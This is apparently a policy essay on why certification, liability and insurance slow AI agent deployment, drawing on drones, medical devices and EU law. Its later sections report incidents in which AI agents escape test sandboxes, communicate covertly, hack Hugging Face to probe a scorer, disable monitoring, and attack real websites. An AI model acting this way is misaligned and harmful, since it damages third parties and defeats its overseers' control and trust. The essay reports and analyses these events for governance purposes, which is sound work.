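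These interviews mostly concern AI that writes code, which is a smaller problem than AI inside the finished product. Once an agent has written a landing-gear program, engineers can read it, trace it to its requirements, test it and freeze it. Aviation standards require separate approval of a software tool only when engineers rely on its output without fully checking it. An airline supplier could therefore use a coding agent today if people or approved tools checked everything it wrote, but the checking would use up much of the time the agent had saved.

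### A certificate for last year's model

Frequent updates complicate certification even if a regulator finds a good way to test an agent. Suppose a developer submits Model 1 for use in hospitals on January 1 and releases a new model every three months. If the review takes 12 months, the developer releases Model 5 on the day Model 1 is certified, so the agent approved for hospitals is four models behind.

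If the regulator now starts reviewing Model 5, the hospitals will use Model 1 for another year and fall up to eight models behind. The regulator could instead review every model as soon as it comes out. The hospitals would then stay about a year behind, but the regulator would have to conduct four reviews at once.

An old model can be safe. Airlines fly with old computers whose faults engineers know well, and a hospital might reasonably prefer an old model for the same reason. But suppose that in month 14 someone discovers a phrase that makes Model 1 ignore its safety instructions. If the developer retrains the model to fix this, the hospitals will be using a version that the regulator never tested. If the regulator insists on a new review first, the hospitals will have to keep the faulty version or stop using the agent in the meantime. The developer might also stop running Model 1 because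 most of its customers have switched to newer models.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, partly solves this problem by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes to its AI and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a program that reads X-rays, since the manufacturer can retrain it and run the same test again. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model whose next version might have abilities that nobody predicted.

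### Medical approval and Europe's postponed rules

Medicine shows how long certification can take for a narrow AI product. In 2013, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported that software could detect diabetic eye disease in photographs. The FDA authorized a descendant of that software, IDx-DR, in April 2018. IDx-DR was the first AI system the agency allowed to make a diagnosis of this kind without a doctor interpreting the image.

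The FDA's review took about three months of those five years. The developers spent much of the rest improving the software and running a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics. A faster review could have saved a few weeks at most, and a shorter trial would have left doctors knowing less about the product. One case can't establish a typical delay, but it shows that a long wait can consist mainly of useful work.

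In the European Union, by contrast, the certification rules themselves are late. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including AI for use in eight sensitive areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the sensitive areas and August 2027 for the products. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready. NBAA has the same complaint about Part 108.

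The two delays have opposite effects, because a late rule holds a technology back only if the technology is illegal without it. Companies need individual permission to fly BVLOS until the FAA finishes Part 108. In the EU, they can sell high-risk AI systems without meeting the high-risk duties until those duties begin, although other laws still apply.

Even when the duties begin, the Act will let developers assess their own compliance for most uses in the sensitive areas, so those systems will not need outside approval before they go on sale. Developers will still have to do the work and could face penalties for doing it badly.

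### Agents that need no certificate

Certification usually covers a particular product for a particular use, such as a drone that carries packages or software that diagnoses eye disease. An office agent that answers email, edits spreadsheets and writes code has no such fixed use. In the United States, a company can generally buy one and start using it the same day without certification.

Syed and colleagues propose matching safeguards to the harm a failure could cause, with scheduling in a moderate category and healthcare in the most serious one. Aviation's five software levels work in much the same way, but each aviation program keeps doing the job engineers assessed it for. A scheduling agent that arranges meetings could start arranging cancer scans the next day if an employee gives it access to a different calendar.

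The EU may extend its rules to more of these agents. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

Many providers will probably respond by rewriting their documents to exclude those uses. A customer that then used the agent to screen job applicants could become legally responsible as the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would normally have to supply technical information and access for testing, but Gardhouse and colleagues note an exception for providers that have clearly said their system should not be adapted for high-risk use. The duty could therefore fall on an employer that knows little about the model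 and has no right to the original provider's help.

The EU also imposes separate duties on developers of the most powerful models. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers test their models for dangerous abilities, including when the models work as agents, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators are involved, but the process is still closer to company testing than to certification. The testing also happens too early to reveal every problem, because a developer cannot foresee all the tools and systems that customers will connect to the model.

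### What certification is good for

Certification can delay a technology, but it can also make it safer. American airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. Certification was only one reason, along with pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigations. It forces a manufacturer to state what its product is supposed to do, look for failures before passengers encounter them, and keep records that investigators can use.

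The Boeing 737 MAX shows both the weakness and the value of certification. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing. A fault in a single sensor could make an automatic system push the aircraft's nose down, and this contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were dangerous, and careful tracing and testing could not correct that.

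After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the fleet. They knew which aircraft had the system and who operated them, and they had the authority to stop every flight. In the United States, the aircraft returned to service about 20 months later, only after Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved new pilot training.

No American regulator could ground an uncertified office agent in this way, because none has a certificate to suspend or a list of the companies using it. If the agent runs on its developer's computers, the developer could switch it off for everyone, but that would normally be the developer's decision. Customers who had downloaded a model to their own computers could keep using it.

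## Liability and insurance as a price on deployment

Liability can hold back even a company that needs nobody's approval to deploy an agent. It adds a cost, which the company can compare with what the agent would earn.

### When deployment pays

Suppose a company cares only about its average profit. It will deploy an agent when:

B > p × H × s + I

Here B is the benefit the company expects from the agent in a year, p is the chance that the agent causes harm in that year, and H is the size of the harm in dollars. The share of the harm that the company expects to pay out of pocket is s, and I is its insurance premium.

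The same condition applies to a single task. An online shop wants an agent to decide refund requests, which would save $2 of staff time on each. The agent gets one request in 100 wrong, a mistake costs $40 on average, and the shop bears the full cost of every mistake. The expected cost is 0.01 × $40 × 1, or 40 cents a request. This is less than the $2 saved, and the shop does not need insurance against such small losses, so it deploys the agent. It would do so at any error rate below 5 percent. It will also learn the real error rate within weeks because it handles many requests.

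Suppose a contractor runs a pumping station that keeps a low-lying district dry. An agent could replace the night shift and save $150,000 a year, but each year there is a 1 in 500 chance that it will stop the pumps during a storm and cause $200 million of flood damage. The expected damage is $400,000 a year, so an uninsured contractor that had to pay for all of it would not use the agent.

The contractor could instead pay $60,000 a year to keep someone on call to approve any command that would stop a pump, which would cut the risk of a flood to 1 in 5,000. The expected damage would fall to $40,000, and the contractor would come out $50,000 ahead. Liability would then delay the agent only until the contractor arranged for someone to supervise it.

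This works only if the contractor would pay. If it has only $20 million, it can cover at most a tenth of the damage, whatever a court awards. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper.

| What the contractor would pay after a flood | Yearly result without the human check | Yearly result with it |
|---|---|---|
| All of the damage | Loses $250,000 | Gains $50,000 |
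| At most $20 million | Gains $110,000 | Gains $86,000 |

The poorer contractor makes more money by letting the agent run the pumps alone. People in the district bear the other nine-tenths of the risk, an expected loss of $360,000 a year.

A company may also avoid paying because nobody can trace the harm to its agent. If an agent works through a clerk's login, the system may record its actions as the clerk's. Syed and colleagues list missing audit trails and harm with no identifiable liable party among the ways that the governance of agents can fail. If investigators would trace only one flood in four to the agent, s falls to 0.25 even for a rich contractor. The contractor's expected payment without the check is then $100,000, and deployment is profitable again.

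Small harms to many people have a similar effect. Suppose a billing agent overcharges a million customers by $5 each. Hardly anyone will sue over $5, and if 2 percent complain and get their money back, the company repays $100,000 and keeps $4.9 million. Class actions exist partly for such cases, but many consumer contracts require customers to arbitrate disputes individually.

Unlike the refund shop, which can measure its risk, the contractor must also mostly guess p. By the rule of thumb for testing, it would take about 1,500 years of operation without a flood, added up across all the stations using the agent, to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk of one is below 1 in 500.

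### The person who answers for a drone flight

Every small drone flight must have a remote pilot in command, who is "directly responsible for" the operation and has final authority over it, according to *Remote pilot in command* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The pilot must be able to direct the drone and must make sure it would pose no undue hazard even if it went out of control.

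The pilot's FAA certificate partly makes up for the drone's lack of an airworthiness certificate. In the FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021), the Transportation Secretary found that small drones could fly safely without airworthiness certificates as long as their pilots had certificates. The FAA keeps the pilots in a national database, and they must show their certificates to police officers who ask. A pilot who wants to fly two drones at once needs a waiver. If a drone falls on a parked car, its registration should lead investigators to the owner, and the owner to the pilot.

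These rules determine whom the FAA can punish. State courts decide who owes money to the owner of the car, and they usually make an employer pay for an employee's careless flying. About 16 commenters on the 2021 rule wanted the FAA to require insurance, and two suggested a minimum of $1 million. The FAA replied that it had no authority to require it, but advised pilots to check their policies.

Liability probably did little to delay small drones, because they can do only limited harm and insurers could price the risk. By September 2020, the 175 holders of waivers to fly over people had reported no injuries on the ground and no property damage above $500. These operators had persuaded the FAA that they were careful, so they may have been safer than average. In 2016 a start-up called Verifly began selling $1 million of drone liability cover from about $10 an hour.

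The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make the company responsible instead of the pilot, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). It would be unfair to blame someone watching several drones for an error in software they did not write. The FAA says the company would still have to record which staff it assigned to each flight.

The change suits autonomous drones because the company chooses the equipment, has more money than its employees and can buy insurance. But it would also remove a personal reason to refuse dangerous flights, because flight coordinators under Part 108, unlike pilots, would have no certificate to lose.

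### Who answers for an agent

AI agents have no equivalent of the remote pilot. Suppose the agent at Maria Lopez's bank moves the insurance off her old house by mistake, and the house burns down. Maria could blame the bank, the company that built the agent or the developer of the model it runs on. The bank might blame Maria for not mentioning her tenants.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents leave these companies knowing even less about one another's work. The bank deals with Maria but may know little about the model, while the model's developer has never heard of landlord mortgages. Software suppliers also commonly cap their liability at roughly a year's fees, so a bank that pays $50,000 a year for its agent might recover only that much toward a $400,000 house.

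Courts have generally not let companies deny responsibility for the systems they deploy. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812. The decision does not bind other courts.

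In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court ruled that the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine broke its contract with a trader by reversing the trader's sales. After a fault on the exchange, the trader's program had sold ether for about 250 times its market price. To decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges considered what the programmer knew when writing the program. This test makes sense for software that follows fixed rules but would work less well for an AI agent, since nobody writes down in advance what the agent will offer.

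A software supplier may also be liable to people who never dealt with it. Derek Mobley says that screening tools Workday supplies to employers helped reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let him pursue the claim that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, acting on their behalf. The ruling did not find that Workday had discriminated.

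None of these cases involved an agent that injured a stranger by doing something nobody had asked for. A stranger injured that way would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A contractor that skipped the $60,000 check at the pumping station was plainly careless by that test, because the check would have prevented $360,000 of expected damage a year.

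*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that courts should reject a company's defense that it could not have foreseen what its agent did, because the legal test is whether the company could foresee the kind of harm, and published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions. If courts agree, each new incident report will weaken the defense for every other company.

Strict liability would make the company pay even if it had been careful. A contractor with someone on call might owe nothing for a flood under a negligence rule, but would owe the full $200 million under strict liability. The paper warns that strict liability would deter companies from using agents unless they had a way to manage and insure the risk. It also proposes its own system for registering agents and recording who is responsible for them, and the case for that system is stronger if existing law looks inadequate.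 Even so, a company has good reason to hesitate to use agents if it cannot limit or insure against a potentially ruinous loss.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. If a defective component caused the harm, the component's maker can be liable too, which could include the developer of the model inside an agent.

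The directive also makes claims easier to prove when harm is hard to trace. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely.

Manufacturers remain responsible for defects in later updates they control. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A developer therefore cannot escape liability just because the model behaved well at release.

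But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and it excludes property and data used only for work. Only individuals can claim. After a flood at the pumping station, homeowners could claim for their furniture if a defect in the agent caused the flood, but a shop could not claim for its stock. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as a refund that an agent wrongly refused.

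A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence easier to prove. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and announced its withdrawal in February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. Claims against a company that carelessly deploys someone else's agent therefore still depend largely on each country's own law.

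American law is less clear. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case will not produce a final ruling on whether such software counts as a product.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can restore the incentive that a poor company lacks. Suppose the town requires the pumping contractor to insure against the full $200 million, and the insurer charges the expected damage plus 25%. The premium would be $500,000 without the human check and $50,000 with it. The contractor would pay for the check even if it had almost no assets.

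This works only if the insurer knows how much safer the check makes the agent. Otherwise it will charge both kinds of contractor the same premium, and the careful one will recover none of its $60,000. Car insurers can estimate risks from millions of past accidents, but insurers of AI agents have few claims to study, and last year's claims may involve models that developers have since replaced.

Agents can also fail together. Thousands of companies may use agents built on the same model, and one fault could affect all of them in the same week, whereas one driver's crash does not usually make other drivers crash. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

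Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover.

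Others sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. Its approach comes closest to what the pumping station needs, because an audit could check whether someone really is on call.

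Insurance exclusions give a large company more reason to wait, because without cover it has to risk its own money. A company with few assets has little to protect and may deploy its agent uninsured.

### California's case against OpenAI

California is testing in court whether a developer is liable for agents that act against its wishes. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The suit's two main claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by deceiving the public, and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community at large (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

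The state argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI deliberately experiments on and trains models without safeguards that it includes in its public models. The state also says OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

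OpenAI says California's lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also points to its published investigations and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Responsibility should be easier to assign here than in most cases, because OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and chose the test. Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). A win for California would be a weaker guide to who is liable when a bank buys an agent from one company that built it on another's model.

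A state can sue when harm is spread so widely that no single victim would find a lawsuit worthwhile. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public would otherwise bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

The fines could still be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant it proves responsible. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by one defendant, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the court could count far more violations, such as one for each customer who saw a misleading statement. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices and change them, and either order could cost the company much more.

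The case may also lead other developers to publish less about their failures, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn from them. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. But California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so publishing less carries a legal risk too.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the claims include negligence and strict liability, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. If that claim succeeds, executives at other companies will have more reason to worry about what they release, even when their companies could easily afford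 the damages.

### Which companies wait

Unclear liability makes some companies wait while others go ahead. Deploying the agent at the pumping station without a human check pays only if s is below 0.375. Suppose two contractors are both advised that s could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. If one plans for an s of 1, it will either wait or pay for the check, while the other, assuming s will be low, lets the agent run the pumps alone. The first stations to use unsupervised agents will therefore tend to belong to companies that are optimistic about the law or have little to lose.

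The reassuring view has some merit for large banks and hospital groups, which own many of the most sensitive systems and have assets, reputations and cautious lawyers. Their s is probably close to 1 for traceable harm, so liability may well keep them from deploying agents until they can supervise them properly.

This protects their own customers, but not people harmed by a less careful company. The FAA's rules on flying out of sight apply to reckless drone operators as well as careful ones, and the agency can refuse a waiver before anyone gets hurt, while a court usually gets involved only afterward. Clearer rules would help, especially if they named the responsible company in advance and required it to carry insurance, as most American states require of drivers. None of the federal bills on advanced AI has become law.

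Governments can also remove the delay by limiting what companies have to pay. In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because an accident could have cost far more than the $60 million per reactor that private insurers offered to cover. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress promised up to $500 million more and capped total liability at $560 million, which left the public to bear any losses above that. Congress could do the same for AI agents in pumping stations, even if the stations' operators had not learned to supervise them.

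## Deployments that need no one's permission

Old systems delay people who need access to them, certification delays people who need approval, and liability delays people who expect to pay for harm. The argument's third premise is that these delays apply to the deployments that could do serious harm. Drones give an early reason to doubt this, because the FAA's rules did little to slow people who ignored them.

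### Drones flown without permission

In January 2025 a man launched a small drone from a parking garage in Santa Monica, California, to look at a wildfire. According to the Justice Department, he flew it more than 2,500 meters, lost sight of it and hit a firefighting plane with two people aboard. The plane landed safely with a hole in its wing. An ordinary consumer drone could already fly beyond its operator's sight, while delivery companies were still waiting for a general rule on such flights.

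The FAA still receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month. The Associated Press analyzed pilots' reports and found that drones accounted for nearly two-thirds of near midair collisions involving airliners at the 30 busiest American airports in 2024. Sightings are unreliable, though. During a scare over New Jersey in late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips, which produced only about 100 leads. Even an unconfirmed sighting can disrupt air travel. In December 2018, reports of drones shut London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day and affected about 1,000 flights, and police never identified an operator.

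Flying a drone into an airliner's path was already illegal, so a slower approval process would not have prevented these flights. Punishment may deter some people, and the man in Santa Monica pleaded guilty. But the companies that asked for permission faced the long wait, and they were probably among the more careful operators.

### Inside AI companies

An AI company needs nobody else's permission to use its own models. This internal deployment can begin long before the public sees a model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. Companies never release some models, but use them internally for office work and research, including research on the next model.

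The three sources of delay have little effect here. The company can build its computer systems around its agents, so they don't need access to an old system. No authority has to certify a model for internal use. California requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but they do not have to wait for the state's approval. Liability matters mainly if outsiders are harmed, and a company may not expect a test on its own computers to harm them.

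In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in led California to sue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

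*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but their messages showed that they thought an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

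OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents get online without permission during training, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
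| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by unidentified AI agents |
| July 19 | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models and datasets. The agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research network, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

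Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, before OpenAI, the company running the agents. OpenAI did not recognize its agents' involvement until nine days after the break-in began, and nearly eight weeks after their first unauthorized internet access. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of its servers.

METR's investigation has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. But OpenAI's own account of what it missed is damaging enough to support the main conclusions without METR's report.

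The incident is strong evidence against the third premise. The model was among OpenAI's most capable, and the company was using it with fewer safeguards than its customers get because it had turned some off to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says the monitoring on its public products would have flagged the attack. A hospital taking years to connect an agent to its pharmacy would not have delayed the incident.

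### On the open internet

Agents also do not need to wait for access to systems that are open to everyone. Most websites exist to serve strangers, and an agent that can use a screen can read their pages and fill in their forms. No regulator certifies agents for browsing. Whoever runs an agent is still liable in principle for harm it causes, but the website's owner has to notice the harm and find out whose agent caused it.

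On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of Australian healthcare got into parts of a Medicare statistics website that the government says were not public. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says the model saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the model also wrote files to a government server, which OpenAI's account does not confirm. Neither OpenAI nor Albanese has reported evidence that the model reached patients' records.

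The harm was therefore small, but detection was slow. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives the timeline. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, about two months after it happened, while reviewing old records because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency responsible then took five days to notify Australia's cybersecurity agency and 12 to ask OpenAI for details.

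Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). But Australia might never have learned of the breach if OpenAI had kept quiet. Liability can deter a company that would keep quiet only if the victim can detect the intrusion without the company's help.

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude. The company told several Claude models that they were attacking simulated systems with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and another uploaded a malicious software package to a public library that programmers use. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports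 that Anthropic notified everyone affected. The size of the search suggests that such incidents can be hard to find, even for a company with a complete record of what its agents did.

Anthropic regards these incidents as less serious than their effects might suggest, because Claude kept to the exercises it had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what it had done. The false instructions excuse some of the behavior but not all of it, because Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic replayed a transcript with clearer signs that the target was real. The website's owner suffered the same harm even though the attack was a mistake.

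Other companies have had similar failures. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. These counts do not show how often agents misbehave, since nobody knows how many incidents the companies missed or how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

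An agent without a login cannot simply move money out of Maria Lopez's bank account, and many sites try to block automated visitors. The easiest systems to reach are usually public ones with limited powers, such as a statistics portal. But in the Hugging Face attack, the agents began getting into private systems with the help of credentials that people had accidentally left in public view.

### Does Europe's research exemption cover these tests?

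The European Union has tried to apply its AI Act to the incidents. Its AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On December 6 the European Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

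The companies may be able to rely on two exclusions in the Act. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service.

The argument for exempting the tests is that OpenAI was studying a research model it never planned to sell. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market". It is unclear how these ideas apply to a model that has never left the company, even if its actions have had effects outside it.

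The Commission takes a broader view, saying that developers of advanced models must control serious risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. It has also acknowledged that the Act required OpenAI to report an incident in May, when models escaped a test, and that OpenAI failed to do so. This implies that the Act covers tests.

Pistillo reads the research exclusion narrowly but considers the wider question of internal deployment open. The words "sole purpose" in Article 2(6) favor a narrow reading, because a model that also writes a company's everyday software is not used only for science. The exclusion in Article 2(8) is also limited, since it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend to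 hold a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

The Commission would probably have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the attack, because OpenAI also sells GPT-5.6 to the public. But the unreleased model caused most of the damage. If the exclusions cover it, the Act will be weakest for the newest models.

Even if the Commission wins, some of its powers will be of little use. It can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but such an order has no effect on a model that was never on that market. A fine would still give companies a reason to be careful, but like liability, it would come after the harm, and it would not make the next company wait for approval before a test.

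### At work, without the employer's approval

Employees may start using AI agents before their employer approves them. Suppose a bank spends two years deciding whether to let an agent change customers' addresses. In the meantime, a clerk could install one on a work laptop and let it use the mainframe under the clerk's own login.

The old system is hardly an obstacle, because the bank has already given the clerk access, and the clerk has skipped the bank's review. If the agent sends statements to a stranger, the bank will usually have to pay, even though it could not weigh the risk of an agent it did not know about. The clerk, who chose to use the agent, gets to go home an hour earlier. The clerk might lose the job if anyone finds out, but that loss is small compared with the harm to customers.

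Employees often break their employers' rules on AI. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, and more than half said they had hidden their use. A ban may come only after employees are already using a tool. In 2023 Samsung banned chatbots such as ChatGPT on company devices after engineers pasted in confidential code. These examples mostly involve chatbots, so they do not show how many employees use unapproved agents.

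Large banks and hospitals can reduce the problem by blocking unapproved software, and a clerk's agent there can do only what the clerk's login allows. A small accounting firm may have neither safeguard. Its bookkeeper may be able to pay every supplier and read every client's tax return, and may also manage the computers.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights (the numbers set during training), so anyone with suitable computers can run the model privately. The developer cannot then watch what users do with it, switch it off or reliably stop them from removing its safeguards. In 2023 researchers reported undoing most of the safety training in one of Meta's largest open models for less than $200.

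Certification does not apply, because someone who downloads a model to commit a crime will not ask a regulator to approve it. Old systems slow a lawful business equally whether it uses an open or a commercial model, but they do not slow a criminal in the same way, since the criminal does not need the system owner's agreement or a reliable connection. Liability is weak when the user is anonymous, abroad or poor, and it may not reach the developer. Europe's new product liability law, for example, excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity.

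When Hugging Face announced the July attack, it did not know whose agents were responsible or which model they used. It found out because OpenAI investigated and came forward. Someone running a downloaded model would have no reason to do that.

Open models were not responsible for the attack, but OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to "soon reach comparable capabilities". The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. If the gap is still similar, years of delay in hospitals and banks will do little to keep a dangerous capability away from criminals.

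Computing costs are more likely to cause delay. Running hundreds of agents for days is expensive, and METR estimated that it used about $400,000 of computing credits just to investigate the attack. A lone criminal would struggle to pay for anything on that scale, though a government or a large criminal group would not. The cost of running a model of a given ability has also tended to fall quickly.

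Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, which helped it analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A ban on open models would have made this analysis harder, though developers could also give trusted investigators access to less restricted commercial models.

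### In the armed forces

Armed forces can largely set their own conditions for using AI. The FAA does not certify the design of military aircraft, and the EU's AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes. Liability to the people harmed is also very weak. In the United States, the law bars claims against the government over wartime combat activities, and the Supreme Court gave military contractors some protection from lawsuits in 1988.

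Military drones developed under these conditions. Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of unmanned vehicles a year, mostly small flying drones, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Neither army had to wait for the FAA to settle right-of-way rules between drones and crewed aircraft. By comparison, American operators have registered a little over a million nonrecreational drones since 2016.

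But even without civil rules, the drones did not become autonomous. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, reports that most of them are only as good as their human pilots. A growing number trail a fiber-optic cable back to the pilot because the enemy can jam radio signals. Autonomy would also protect a drone from jamming, but small drones cannot carry enough computing power for the best models. The best object-detection software that fits on such devices performs about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions.

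Armed forces also have old systems and slow institutions. Steckler identifies eight kinds of barrier to military AI, including bureaucracy, testing requirements and the difficulty of integrating new tools. The U.S. Army took 12 years to settle on a new fitness test. Steckler expects a major war to lower most of the barriers, but thinks integrating AI on a large scale would remain difficult however urgent it became.

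Software for choosing targets has spread faster than autonomous weapons. An American official quoted by Steckler said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude to its Maven system raised it to 5,000. At that rate, 100 people working eight-hour shifts would have less than ten minutes to check each target. Maven does not fire weapons itself, but people who have to approve so many of its suggestions may not examine them closely.

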